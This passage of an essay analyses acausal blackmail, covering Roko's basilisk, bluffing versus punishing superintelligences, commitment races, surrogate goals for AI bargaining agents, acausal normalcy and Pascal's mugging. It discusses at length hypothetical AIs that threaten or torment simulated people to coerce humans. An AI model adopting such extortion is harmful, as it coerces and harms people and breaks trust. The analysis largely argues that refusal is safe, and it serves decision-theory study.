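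Horosphere also considers an AI that runs through the human's reasoning in a sealed-off part of its mind, concludes that it should punish, and then ignores that conclusion. If the AI could do this, Horosphere writes, the human must have been wrong to find the argument sound. That is true, but it is also the weak point in the case, because the AI can consider whether this particular human could tell if it bluffed, which the human's argument leaves out. If the human couldn't tell, the AI saves resources by not carrying out the punishment. The two are therefore not doing the same reasoning, and the human cannot find out where the AI's reasoning goes beyond their own.

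The comparison with chess fails for a similar reason. It is easy to predict what strong chess programs have in common, such as valuing the queen, because they all aim to win. An AI that really punishes and an AI that bluffs are also alike in that both are very capable and want the target to fear them and comply. A crude model captures only these shared traits, so the target cannot use it to work out whether the AI would carry out its threat.

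One reader of *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* suggested studying whether acausal blackmail could happen to a computer program, because all of its reasoning would have to be explicit. Horosphere replied that no single possible world could settle the question, because the answer depends on the proportion of worlds of each kind. But a very simple program shows the problem. Suppose it reads a description of a threatener, complies if it can show from the description that the threatener punishes refusals, and otherwise refuses. The description contains only what a person knows, which is that somewhere there is a very capable agent that wants to exist and understands decision theory. This fits both an AI that punishes and an AI that bluffs, so the program gives the same answer to both, and d is exactly zero. A program that complies whenever it reads the description would also have a d of zero,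 because it would comply with the bluffer too.

Horosphere could reply that the description only seems to fit both. Perhaps every ideal reasoner with those goals would end up with the same policy, and a person who reasoned correctly could work out which one it is. This is the most promising way for a threat based on a crude model to work. But the person would need a theory of how ideal logical agents treat weaker ones, and existing theories aren't developed enough to give a definite answer. A lucky guess isn't enough, because the person would have made the same guess if the policy had been different.

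A correct answer would also have to change what the person does. Another commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* points out that people can understand a decision theory in depth without deciding by it. So x in the formula can be small even for someone whose t and f are far apart.

None of this proves that every human has a d below 10^−20. Nobody could measure d that precisely, and a person's beliefs about AI in general may well be slightly more accurate than chance. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on the claim that this general accuracy doesn't help a person distinguish a threat from a perfect bluff. The claim is plausible because the bluffer is much better at seeing what the target can detect than the target is at detecting it, but this comparison of the two minds doesn't provide an estimate of d.

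Sisyphus's alien is meant to be easier to model than a superintelligence, but a target would have to model the alien's machine too. The alien can ask the machine whether that particular target would notice a bluff, and the alien's policy will depend on the answer.

The alien might also be vindictive and punish refusals whether or not doing so benefits it, as people sometimes do. The condition for a real threat then no longer applies. Among people who know each other, a reputation for revenge makes threats believable. But a distant target has never heard of this alien and can't tell it from a forgiving one or one that only pretends to be vindictive. Vindictiveness would therefore give the alien a motive to punish, but wouldn't make anyone on Earth more likely to comply.

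### Punishing in only a few worlds

Horosphere also responds to the objection that punishment wastes resources. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that this objection works only if an AI values the share of its universe it would use for punishment more than the additional share of possible worlds in which the threat brings it into existence. An AI could also use fewer resources by punishing refusals only in worlds with some rare, randomly distributed property.

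Horosphere is right that cost alone doesn't defeat the threat, since with G/C at 10^20 even the full price of punishing is tiny beside the possible gain. The random scheme is meant to make it smaller still. If the AI punishes in a share s of worlds, and d_s is the increase in compliance that this reduced threat produces compared with a bluff, the condition becomes

d_s × G > s × (1 − p) × C.

What the scheme achieves depends on how d_s changes with s.

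If the target can't tell a real threat from a bluff, d_s is zero for every s. The AI then uses fewer resources but still gains nothing from them, so it does best by setting s to zero, which is the same as bluffing.

If the target can tell, and responds in proportion to the risk, punishing in a tenth of worlds produces about a tenth of the extra compliance. With p close to zero, s appears on both sides and cancels, so the threat is worth making under the random scheme only if it would have been worth making anyway.

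The scheme helps the AI if a small chance of punishment frightens the target nearly as much as a certain one. Then d_s stays close to d while the AI uses fewer resources on punishment. If d is 10^−24, which was too low before, the threat would become worthwhile for the AI once it punished in fewer than one world in 10,000. People sometimes react to small risks in this way, so this version deserves to be taken more seriously than the post's LessWrong score suggests.

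However, the target would now have to distinguish an AI that punishes very rarely from one that never does, which is harder than distinguishing always from never. If the AI punishes in one world in 100,000, a target who simulated it under randomly varied conditions would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one punishment. Punishing less often therefore saves the AI resources but increases the computation needed to check its threat.

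Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulation shows exactly what the other player will do, including the result of any random choice, and suggest relaxing this in later work. Under their assumption, one run would show what the AI does in the target's own world. In 99,999 worlds out of 100,000 the target would see that no punishment was coming and would refuse, so the AI would get its extra compliance only in the few worlds where it did punish. If the result of the random choice stays hidden, the target has to learn the AI's policy from many runs or from its code, and a person can do neither.

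## Refusing to respond to threats

Some targets, such as an AI that has read the threatener's code, might be able to tell a real threat from a bluff, but they can still refuse. If the threatener can predict the refusal, it has no reason to make the threat. Yudkowsky recommended refusing all acausal blackmail in a 2010 comment, and a small game shows when this policy works.

### A game in three moves

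In the earlier example, the threatener demands $5 and can do $10 of harm at a cost of $1 to itself. It moves first, and either threatens the target or leaves it alone. A threatened target either complies or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener either punishes it or does nothing.

| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target complies | +$5 | −$5 |
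| Threat, refusal, punishment | −$1 | −$10 |
| Threat, refusal, nothing more | 0 | 0 |

If the target refuses, a threatener that is free to choose drops the threat, because carrying it out would cost $1 and dropping it costs nothing. The target can foresee this and refuses, so the threat earns nothing. To make the threat work, the threatener has to give up the option of dropping it. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) models this kind of commitment as a cut in the game tree, where a player removes some of its own later moves.

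Suppose that the threatener has made this cut, and that the target complies whenever complying loses less than refusing. The target would comply with the threat, because losing $5 is better than losing $10. The threatener foresees this and makes the threat, because gaining $5 is better than gaining nothing, and the target loses $5.

Now suppose the target first cuts its own option of complying. A threatener that is bound to punish would then lose $1 by making a threat, so it leaves the target alone. This target would lose $10 instead of $5 if a threat did come, but because none comes, it loses nothing.

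In acausal blackmail, the blackmailer threatens by adopting a policy of punishing refusals, and each side learns of the other's choice only by predicting it.

Schwarz points out that pride would be enough to make a target refuse, without an unusual decision theory. If giving in would feel as bad as losing another $6, complying would be as bad as losing $11, so refusing would be better even on the causal rule. He suggests that this is how evolution could have produced creatures that resist blackmail.

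### A letter about termites

Functional decision theory recommends refusal even to an agent without pride. Its proponents often illustrate this with XOR blackmail ("XOR" means that exactly one of two statements is true). *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) uses this case to argue against evidential decision theory.

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and very accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

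- She has no termites and will pay.
- She has termites and won't pay.

The letter explains all this. She receives it and has to decide whether to pay.

An evidential reasoner pays. Given that the letter has come, paying means there are no termites and refusing means there are, so paying is much better news. A causal reasoner refuses, because paying does nothing to the termites. A functional reasoner also refuses, but for a different reason. She thinks that a different decision would have changed whether the letter came, but not whether the house had termites. If P is the probability of termites, *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives her expected results as

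pay: −1,001,000 × P − 1,000 × (1 − P)

refuse: −1,000,000 × P.

Paying is $1,000 worse whatever P is. This calculation counts the $1,000 even when no letter comes, so it slightly overstates the loss from paying. Suppose that 1% of houses have termites. People who would pay get the letter only when they don't have termites, and they lose $10,990 on average, while people who would refuse get it only when they do have termites, and they lose $10,000 on average. Both groups are equally likely to have termites, so the $990 difference comes entirely from the payments.

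In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name because this isn't blackmail in the usual sense. The predictor didn't put the termites there and doesn't threaten to. Someone who refuses to pay gets a free warning about an infestation from the letter.

His objection also limits what the case can show about threats. In XOR blackmail, refusing does no harm, so causal and functional reasoners agree. In the $5 game, refusing a committed threatener brings on $10 of harm, and a causal reasoner without pride pays. A functional reasoner refuses if she thinks that being the sort of person who refuses would have stopped the threat. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes how the two reasoners differ in what they imagine would have happened if they had paid: the causal reasoner thinks the letter would still have come, which would make the predictor wrong, while the functional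 reasoner thinks it would not have come.

### If the threat comes anyway

Schwarz thinks functional decision theory's advice to refuse is absurd once a threat has arrived. In his example, someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and knows that nothing similar will happen again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but occasionally makes a mistake. He says the victim should obviously pay. People who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed, but Schwarz considers this irrelevant because the victim already has been. He admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

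The disagreement is partly about when to evaluate the choice. Before any threat, the best policy depends on what sort of blackmailers exist. Suppose that a share s of them threaten everybody, out of stubbornness or by mistake, and a share v threaten only people who they predict will pay. If the demand is D and the harm is H, someone who always refuses expects to lose s × H, and someone who always pays expects to lose (s + v) × D. Refusing is better if

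s / (s + v) < D / H.

In the $5 game, this means fewer than half of the blackmailers who would threaten a payer are of the first kind. In Schwarz's example, if ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, it means fewer than one in a million are. Refusal is therefore a good policy against blackmailers who respond to it, but against stubborn ones it loses much more than paying would when the harm is much larger than the demand.

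That is awkward for acausal blackmail, in which the imagined harm is usually enormous. But unlike Schwarz's victim, the target of acausal blackmail has received nothing. It has no evidence that a stubborn threatener has singled it out, so it has to guess how likely such a threatener is and what that threatener would want. Possible rival threateners make this guessing harder, because their demands conflict.

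### Refusing most of the time

Sisyphus objected that no human can commit to refusing with complete certainty, and that some version of the target in some branch will give in. Both points are true, but a threatener needs more than an occasional success. If a share q of targets comply, and none would have done what the threatener wants without the threat, the $5 threat pays only if

q × $5 > (1 − q) × $1,

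or q is greater than one sixth. At 50% compliance, the threatener gains $2 per target on average. At 10% it loses 40 cents. A target that refuses most of the time therefore gets most of the benefit of a perfect commitment, and if only one version of a person in a million gives in, the threatener loses almost the full dollar each time.

The share of targets who must comply for a threat to be profitable falls as the potential gain grows. At the earlier ratio of 10^20 between gain and expenditure, one in 10^20 would be enough. No human group refuses that reliably, so refusal alone doesn't make the threat unprofitable. The threatener's reason not to carry it out is that a target who gives in to a real threat would almost certainly have given in to a bluff.

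A threatener that can predict individuals threatens only the people who would comply. If it can predict only how a group behaves, it has to threaten everyone in the group or no one. In the $5 game, if more than five people in six refuse, they also protect those who would have given in, much as vaccinated people protect the unvaccinated. If fewer refuse, the refusers face punishment because of what the others do. An alien in another branch can only sample people of a certain kind, so it has to threaten all of them or none.

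### Racing to commit

Either player can gain by cutting the game tree first, so each has a reason to hurry. In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that judge every act only by its expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash. The equivalent of a crash in the $5 game happens when the threatener has committed to punishing and the target has committed to refusing, so the threatener loses $1 and the target loses $10.

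An agent commits "first" here if it fixes its policy before it has worked out the other agent's, regardless of clock time. An agent that thinks for longer learns more about others' commitments and then gives in to them. Agents are therefore under pressure to commit early, when they understand least. Kokotajlo isn't certain that this will be a serious problem, and Yudkowsky is more hopeful that capable agents would find a way out.

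A human target can't see a superintelligence's commitments, so they stay out of this race and are better off, like the weaker reasoner in *Agent Simulates Predictor*. Kokotajlo also says that agents can't bluff in acausal bargaining because many others observe each agent's thoughts. That might be true of superintelligences that can model one another, but not of a person facing an alien.

Updateless decision theory is meant to avoid the race by having an agent follow the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its own situation. Kokotajlo compares adopting it to making many commitments at once. Which policy looks best depends on the agent's initial beliefs. By the formula for s and v, an updateless agent that initially expected mostly stubborn threateners would give in, and would keep doing so even after learning that hardly any threateners were stubborn.

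### Commitments with conditions

Commitments could be less dangerous if they depended on what the other side commits to. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that no one-sided promise leads both players to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, so game theorists turned to promises conditional on the other player's promise. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, extended the idea in 2023 to players with private information. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarizes their work as showing that players can sustain efficient outcomes if they can disclose that information conditionally.

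*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments may also bring the ability to make credible threats. Ransomware, for instance, works better if the hacker can commit to restoring the victim's files after payment.

Conditional commitments can also conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants must agree on one of three meeting times. The first time is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they choose different times, both get nothing. Each side believes that the other's program will probably give in to a firm demand, so each submits a program that always insists on its own favourite time. The programs therefore choose different times and both sides get nothing,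 even though the programs could read each other.

Their remedy is to add a second step. Each program works out what would happen if both followed their original plans. If the result is wasteful and both programs accept the same improvement, they switch to it. Otherwise, they keep to their original plans. In the example, they meet at the third time. DiGiovanni and colleagues make certain assumptions about what the players believe, chiefly that nobody will punish a willingness to renegotiate. Under these assumptions, they prove that each player expects to do at least as well by being willing to renegotiate. This guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff it could get in any outcome that wastes nothing.

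For a blackmail target, that guarantee is rather weak. In the $5 game, handing over the $5 wastes nothing, since the threatener gains what the target loses. If the theorem carries over, renegotiation would spare the target the $10 of harm but guarantee only that it loses no more than $5.

All of this also requires some kind of contact. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* notes that players have to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical even for ordinary AI systems. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies a weaker requirement, that the others can verify commitments afterwards. A person and an alien in another branch can't verify each other's commitments at any point.

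### Threats and hard bargains

A policy of ignoring threats needs a way to recognise them. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. Many years later they meet and end up in a war that neither wanted.

He gives two rules for fair division that could cause this. The Nash solution chooses the split with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and B has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about $67 and B about $33, because A can use twice as much money as B. A demand by A for $67 is therefore fair under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution but bullying under the Nash solution.

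B can accept the demand for $67 slightly less than three times in four. A then gets just under $50 on average, so it gains nothing by asking for more than B thinks is fair, and the two still reach a deal most of the time.

Another approach is to look for a rule of division that, unlike the older CoCo value, doesn't reward the power to do harm. In the $5 game, the CoCo value starts with an equal split of the best total the two sides could reach together, which is 0. It then adjusts the split by a contest in which each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. If the threatener did the harm, it would lose $1 and the target would lose $10, a difference of $9. The threatener gets half of this difference, so the target owes it $4.50 for not attacking.

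*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a LessWrong post, proposes an alternative called the ROSE value. Under this rule, giving a player a button that only destroys what the other player has doesn't change the division, however powerful the button is. A threatener whose only asset was such a button would get nothing.

The baseline is a problem even under this rule, because whether someone is bargaining or threatening depends on where the game begins. Suppose a baker can either sell a loaf to Alice or throw it away. The ROSE value gives him about a cent for it, since throwing it away would only hurt Alice. A baker who expected that would never have baked the loaf, so he has to agree on a price before he starts. The rule is also vulnerable to some conditional threats, and its author's later attempts to fix this were unfinished.

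Surrogate goals avoid the question of a fair baseline. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a business owner, Bob, whose AI agent makes decisions for him. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market. Bob can instruct his agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely as before to get her way, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob comes to no harm. The method works only if Alice believes that the agent cares about the burning, and no person could convince a distant alien that they would be as upset by it burning its own money as by the original threat.

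The baseline problem is less serious for acausal blackmail than for the baker. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a threatened act as one that harms the target and would not otherwise interest the threatener. An alien that mistreats simulated people only to influence somebody else clearly fits this description. A target can refuse the alien's demand without a theory of fair prices.

### People who have made no commitment

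A threatener's gain depends on what people do, so a vow to refuse blackmail is useful only if it changes their behavior. Most people have never made such a vow and couldn't be sure of keeping one. But someone who has never heard of decision theory, and who wouldn't rearrange their life for an imagined alien, is as poor a target as someone who has sworn to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares say something similar about ideal agents, which they think don't need binding commitments because they can adopt the best disposition at the moment of choice.

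Having already worried about the threat doesn't change this either. A threatener gains nothing from worry unless it leads to compliance, and a simulation detailed enough to show someone lying awake over the idea would also show them not doing what the alien wanted. If the worry raises the chance of compliance from zero to one in a thousand, a threatener in the $5 game still loses more than 99 cents by threatening that person. Someone who has already acted out of fear, perhaps by giving money, can stop, and any prediction good enough to include the donations would also include the end of them.

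Refusal doesn't deter a threatener that can't predict the person, or one that punishes people whatever they do. But a threatener that can't predict the person would never learn that the original person had complied, and complying wouldn't influence one that punishes regardless. The only remaining reason to comply would be the chance of being one of the threatener's copies, and that chance depends on how copies are counted.

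People who can't bind themselves also avoid the mistakes that binding commitments make possible. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He now writes that he is glad he couldn't actually commit to anything at the time.

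## Conflicting demands and very small probabilities

Anyone who wanted to give in to a distant threatener would first have to work out what it wants. If another threatener might want the opposite, obeying one could mean disobeying the other. Philosophers know this difficulty from Pascal's wager, an old argument for believing in God.

### Many gods and many aliens

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to live as a believer. If God exists, a believer gains an infinite reward, and if not, a believer loses only some worldly pleasures. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the argument seems to work however unlikely God is. The many-gods objection is that the argument works equally well for other gods. Because a god could instead reward honest doubters and turn believers away, the same reasoning also makes doubt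 prudent.

The objection also applies to acausal blackmail, where the numbers are finite. Let a be the probability that some threatener will harm the target for not doing X, and b the probability that some threatener will harm the target for doing it. If the harm is H in both cases and doing X costs the target c, then doing X is better only if

(a − b) × H > c.

The total danger, a + b, does not appear in this condition. If a and b are equal, the left side is zero, and the target should do whatever it would have done anyway.

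It is much harder to say whether they are equal. In the reply to sisyphus, Parabalt tried counting the conceivable cases, which include infinitely many gods who reward people whatever they think of Pascal's argument, infinitely many who punish them, and infinitely many realities with no god. Parabalt treated the three groups as interchangeable, so the good and neutral cases make up two thirds of the total.

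That fraction depends on how one sorts the cases. If we divide the punishing gods into those who punish belief, those who punish doubt and those who punish everybody, there are five groups, and the good and neutral ones make up only two fifths. There is no logical reason to prefer three groups to five, and counting members doesn't help, because infinite groups have no natural ratio. Even if two thirds were right, it would not be reassuring, since it leaves a one in three chance of punishment. In any case, the decision depends on the difference between a and b, which the fraction doesn't measure.

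Parabalt soon gave up equal weights for both gods and aliens. Parabalt argued that a god with a better than usual chance of existing would probably leave evidence, and since there is none, the neutral case deserves most of the weight. For aliens, Parabalt fell back on the objection that nobody knows the proportions, which is a better argument than the count. Someone who has no idea whether a is larger than b has no reason to do X or avoid it, except for c, which they do know about.

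Sisyphus answered a similar objection by citing LessWrong's description of acausal trade, in which an agent estimates how likely each possible partner is to exist and divides its favours accordingly. A superintelligence might manage this, but a person has no such estimates. Dividing one's efforts also works only for compatible demands, such as requests from two charities. If one alien wants a person to order chocolate ice cream and another wants vanilla, the person can't satisfy both, and only the difference between the two aliens' probabilities matters.

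### Demands that might converge

Cancellation is most convincing when the demand is arbitrary. In one of sisyphus's examples, an alien wants someone to flush a straw down a toilet at 3 a.m. because a long chain of consequences will bring Earth's future AI slightly closer to the alien's values. The same chain would move the AI away from another alien's values, and no human could trace it.

Other demands are easier to guess. Almost any agent with goals can pursue them better if it exists, so "help me exist" is a natural demand for a future AI to make. An AI that punished people for helping it would be very strange. Roko's demand is also famous. A threat of this kind works only on people who think of it, so an AI might do better to adopt the demand that people already expect. These are reasons to think that a is larger than b.

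"Help me exist" is a different demand for each AI that makes it. Every candidate in an election wants votes, but knowing this doesn't tell anyone whom to vote for. If two possible AIs have opposed goals, helping the first makes the second less likely to exist, so the second has the same motive to punish people who help the first as the first has to punish people who don't.

Superintelligences with slightly different goals might regard each other as nearly the same being and act together, and all those that care nothing for humans might gain if people hurried to build one of them. But an AI that is content for any similar AI to exist has little to gain from one person's help, because one will probably exist anyway. If each AI instead cares about small changes in its own chances relative to the others', their demands conflict again. An AI that shared human values might also want people not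 to reward extortion.

None of this makes a and b exactly equal, so cancellation weakens Roko's demand without removing it. The case against his version therefore still depends mainly on the target's inability to detect a bluff.

Convergence helps less in the case of sisyphus's alien. When pressed on what the alien wanted, sisyphus suggested that it might want humans to build a superintelligence that shares its values. Many aliens might want the same kind of thing, but each would have different values, and a target who doesn't know an alien's values can't build a superintelligence that shares them.

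### Harm that does not depend on the choice

Sisyphus wasn't comforted by the idea that conflicting demands cancel out. If one alien punishes people for ordering chocolate and another punishes them for ordering vanilla, a person gets punished either way, which sisyphus thought was worse than having one demand to obey.

If the two aliens are equally likely, the expected harm is the same for both flavours, and the person may as well order the one they like. A harm that comes whatever someone does isn't blackmail, because compliance doesn't prevent it, and it gives them no reason to choose one action over another.

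It is also unclear why the aliens would keep punishing anyone. If their threats cancel out and people order what they like, both aliens are spending resources on punishments that achieve nothing.

Some might do this out of spite or by mistake. Sisyphus accepted that, under many-worlds, some branches contain AIs that value harming people for its own sake. But such an AI doesn't need its victims to have heard of acausal blackmail, so learning about the idea doesn't affect whether it harms them. Friendly beings may also simulate people because they like them. They get what they want by running the simulation, whereas a blackmailer would rather use the computing power for something else. That is some reason to expect friendly simulations to be more common, although nobody can say by how much.

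### Whether knowing the idea raises the risk

Sisyphus's main worry was that learning about acausal blackmail might itself be dangerous. A blackmailer has no incentive to threaten people who have never heard of such threats, so understanding them seems to make someone worth threatening.

Knowing about acausal blackmail is necessary for being a target but far from enough. The person would also have to know what the threatener wants and whether it is bluffing, and would then have to give in. Similarly, a shopkeeper has to know what a protection racket is before a remark about how easily shops catch fire can frighten him, but racketeers look for shopkeepers who will pay, and knowing about rackets doesn't make him willing to pay.

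A threatener that can predict groups but not individuals might target people who have heard of acausal blackmail, although many of them, like Raemon's acquaintances, would ignore the threat. People who have never heard of it can't comply, so learning about it might raise a person's risk from zero to slightly above zero. Nobody can estimate the increase. The only protection anyone has proposed is to refuse, which doesn't require knowing more about the threatener.

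*Worrying less about acausal extortion* argues that people should stop thinking about these threats if doing so is dangerous, and that worrying about them is mostly a waste of time if it isn't. These two cases leave out a third, in which the danger is real and more thought would reveal a way to avoid it. Raemon includes this in a list of hypotheses for worried readers to consider, but argues that any dangerous edge case would more likely get worse with further thought.

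### Acausal normalcy

The cases so far involve one target and a few rival threateners. Critch thinks it is a mistake to concentrate on single deals of this kind. In his alternative, which he calls acausal normalcy, a very large number of civilisations reason about one another using short arguments such as Payor's lemma instead of simulations.

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes Critch's explanation that a civilisation can work out what nearly all its distant partners value, and so please them all with the same effort it would take to please one. Civilisations might also agree on norms and refuse to trade with any that break them. Critch compares the reasoning they would need to moral philosophy, in which people already ask what beings who reflect on how to behave would agree to.

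Critch's main suggestion for a shared norm is respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means getting the consent of whoever is on the other side. He contrasts a rule against entering someone's home without consent with a rule that people should copy each season's fashions. Outsiders can also recognise what the first rule is about, so minds that have never met are more likely to arrive at it. On a cosmic scale, a civilisation would need some form of consent before filling another's surroundings with copies of itself.

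Making copies of people in order to mistreat them would clearly violate such a norm. The norm could also make threats less worthwhile. If other civilisations refuse to trade with blackmailers, a threat has to gain more than the combined value of the lost trade and the resources used for punishments. But those civilisations would have to identify the blackmailers by reasoning alone, which might be possible for superintelligences that understand one another well. Refusing to trade also wouldn't deter a threatener that doesn't want to trade.

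Critch points out that humans often treat each other badly despite having norms, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey the cosmic norms. He also writes that, after proving theorems about acausal trade, he doesn't believe it involves any powerful dangerous ideas that survive careful reasoning.

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, asked why civilisations would settle on norms at all. Each could instead work out its values, express them as a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and merge it with everyone else's. Critch replied that merging is risky. The civilisations have to choose how to combine their functions, and one might have exaggerated its preferences beforehand to get a larger share. They would therefore need rules about boundaries before they could merge safely.

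Dai's other doubt is harder to answer. He thinks humanity has a high chance of losing control of AI and sees no reason to consider our species unusual in this. Most members of the acausal economy might then be AIs that other civilisations created by accident, and nobody knows what norms they would choose.

Kosoy likes the idea of considering the whole economy instead of one trade at a time, but doubts that its norms would resemble human morality. They might depend on facts about the universe that humans haven't discovered. For example, if most civilisations had some reason to hate logarithmic spirals, there would be a norm against them that nobody on Earth suspects. She adds that Critch has produced little convincing mathematics to show that boundaries would be central to these norms.

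She also questions whether the norms would protect humans. Agents usually treat others well to be treated well in return, and an agent with little to fear has less need to do so. Powerful agents might not consider humans advanced enough to count. They might even hold humanity's treatment of animals against it. Raemon, who is more sympathetic to Critch, compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, only some of whom are friendly.

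Beings that ignored humans because humans had nothing to offer would also gain nothing by threatening them. This is only partly reassuring, because farmers gain a lot from cattle without bargaining with them. Acausal normalcy gives some reason to expect blackmail to be unpopular among distant civilisations, but it is too speculative to guarantee this.

### Pascal's mugging

Even if the rival demands nearly cancel and most threats are bluffs, a frightened person could still say that there is a tiny probability that a threat is real, and that the harm is large enough to make up for the low probability. Philosophers call this reasoning Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky gave it in 2007.

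In the version by Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a magical reward in return. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion (10^16) that the mugger will keep his word. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days. The expected gain is

10^−16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 days.

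Pascal can't find a mistake in the arithmetic, and hands over the wallet.

Yudkowsky's original mugger makes a threat instead of a promise. *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that committing in advance to ignore all blackmail easily solves this version, while Bostrom's version remains difficult. This solution is incomplete, because a stubborn mugger might carry out the threat anyway. If there is no limit to the harm a mugger can threaten, even a small chance of this brings the problem back.

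Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue. Their Pascal first tries making his probability fall as the promised reward grows. For x days of bliss, he puts it at

1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)),

so that no single promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then announces that for every promise of x days, 2^x colleagues are silently making the same promise. The total expected reward now has no limit. Pascal could choose a probability that falls even faster, but he would be choosing it only to keep his wallet.

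A stranger offers Pascal a better answer, which is that he might just as easily be rewarded for keeping his wallet as for handing it over. The mugger has only drawn attention to one unlikely reward. Pascal has no reason to give either set of possibilities a greater expected value, so he can ignore both. Hiller and Hasan model this answer on the many-gods objection, although they note that Yudkowsky did not think it solved the problem.

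The argument is not that people should ignore small risks in general. If Pascal steps away from the mugger, he lowers the chance that the mugger will knock him out, and stepping away creates no equally likely danger. A demand about ice cream has no such connection to safety. Roko's demand has a slightly stronger one, because people can at least see why an AI might want to exist.

Hiller and Hasan also argue that the mugger's request is evidence against his claim, since someone with nearly unlimited powers would hardly need a wallet. An acausal blackmailer makes no request at all. At one point in the dialogue, the mugger tells readers to imagine that he is secretly the next person they will meet and has an unspoken offer for them. This is very close to acausal blackmail, in which the target has to imagine both the threatener and the threat.

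### One case, several answers

Bostrom's numbers also apply to a threat. Suppose someone would lose one day by doing X, and refusing has a probability of 10^−16 of bringing harm as bad as losing 10^18 happy days. Considered alone, the threat has an expected harm of 100 days, so complying looks better by 99 days.

Now add the rival threatener, who punishes anyone who does X, with probability b. Complying is still better unless b is at least 99% of a. The match has to be closer if the threatened harm is larger and a stays the same:

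| Threatened harm | Largest gap between a and b that still favours refusing |
|---|---|
| 10^18 days | 1% of a |
| 10^20 days | 0.01% of a |
| 10^24 days | 0.000001% of a |

Nobody can estimate the two probabilities this precisely. Hiller and Hasan's answer therefore works when a person has no reason to favour one side, but it can fail if they have even a weak reason and the harm is unlimited.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed reducing the probability instead. If one person's choice determines the fate of N others, at most one person in N can be in that position, so one should divide the probability of being that person by about N. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls this a leverage penalty. Suppose the harm is one lost day for each of 10^18 people. The probability then falls to 10^−34 and the expected harm to 10^−16 of a day. Threatening more people doesn't help the threatener, because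 the probability falls as fast as the number of people rises.

According to Wikipedia, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might rule out claims probable enough to deserve attention. Someone who really could save 10^18 people would need evidence strong enough to overcome odds of 10^18 to one, and might never find any. The penalty also doesn't cover every kind of acausal blackmail. It applies if one original person decides what happens to many copies, but not if each copy faces punishment only for its own refusal. In that case no one has unusual leverage, and the result depends on how much weight the copies have.

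Another possibility is to treat probabilities below some cutoff as zero. A *Summary* of work by the philosopher Petra Kosonen notes that this protects people from Pascal's mugging. If the cutoff is one in 10 billion, Pascal can ignore the threat in the example. But almost any event is improbable if described in enough detail. Hiller and Hasan's mugger might knock Pascal out at any of a quadrillion moments, each with a tiny probability, and Pascal would be foolish to ignore all of them.

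Finally, there could be a limit to how bad any outcome can be. If no harm counts for more than 10^12 lost days, about 2.7 billion years, then the expected harm in the example is at most 10^−4 of a day, or about nine seconds, which isn't worth giving up a day to avoid.

### What each way out costs

Each of these answers has an unwelcome consequence elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why with the example of a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on, multiplying the years by ten and reducing the probability by 0.1% each time. Every exchange looks attractive. After 50,000 of them, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than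 a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and dies that night.

Any theory of how to value such tickets has to do at least one of the following:

- It can be reckless, and give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one.
- It can be timid, and sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large increase in the benefit to avoid a slight fall in its probability.
- It can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

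The same choice arises with harms. Someone who complies with an acausal threat because of a minute chance of an enormous harm is reckless in this sense. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) calls a similar view fanaticism. On that view, even a tiny chance of a sufficiently extreme disaster can be worse than any given bad outcome.

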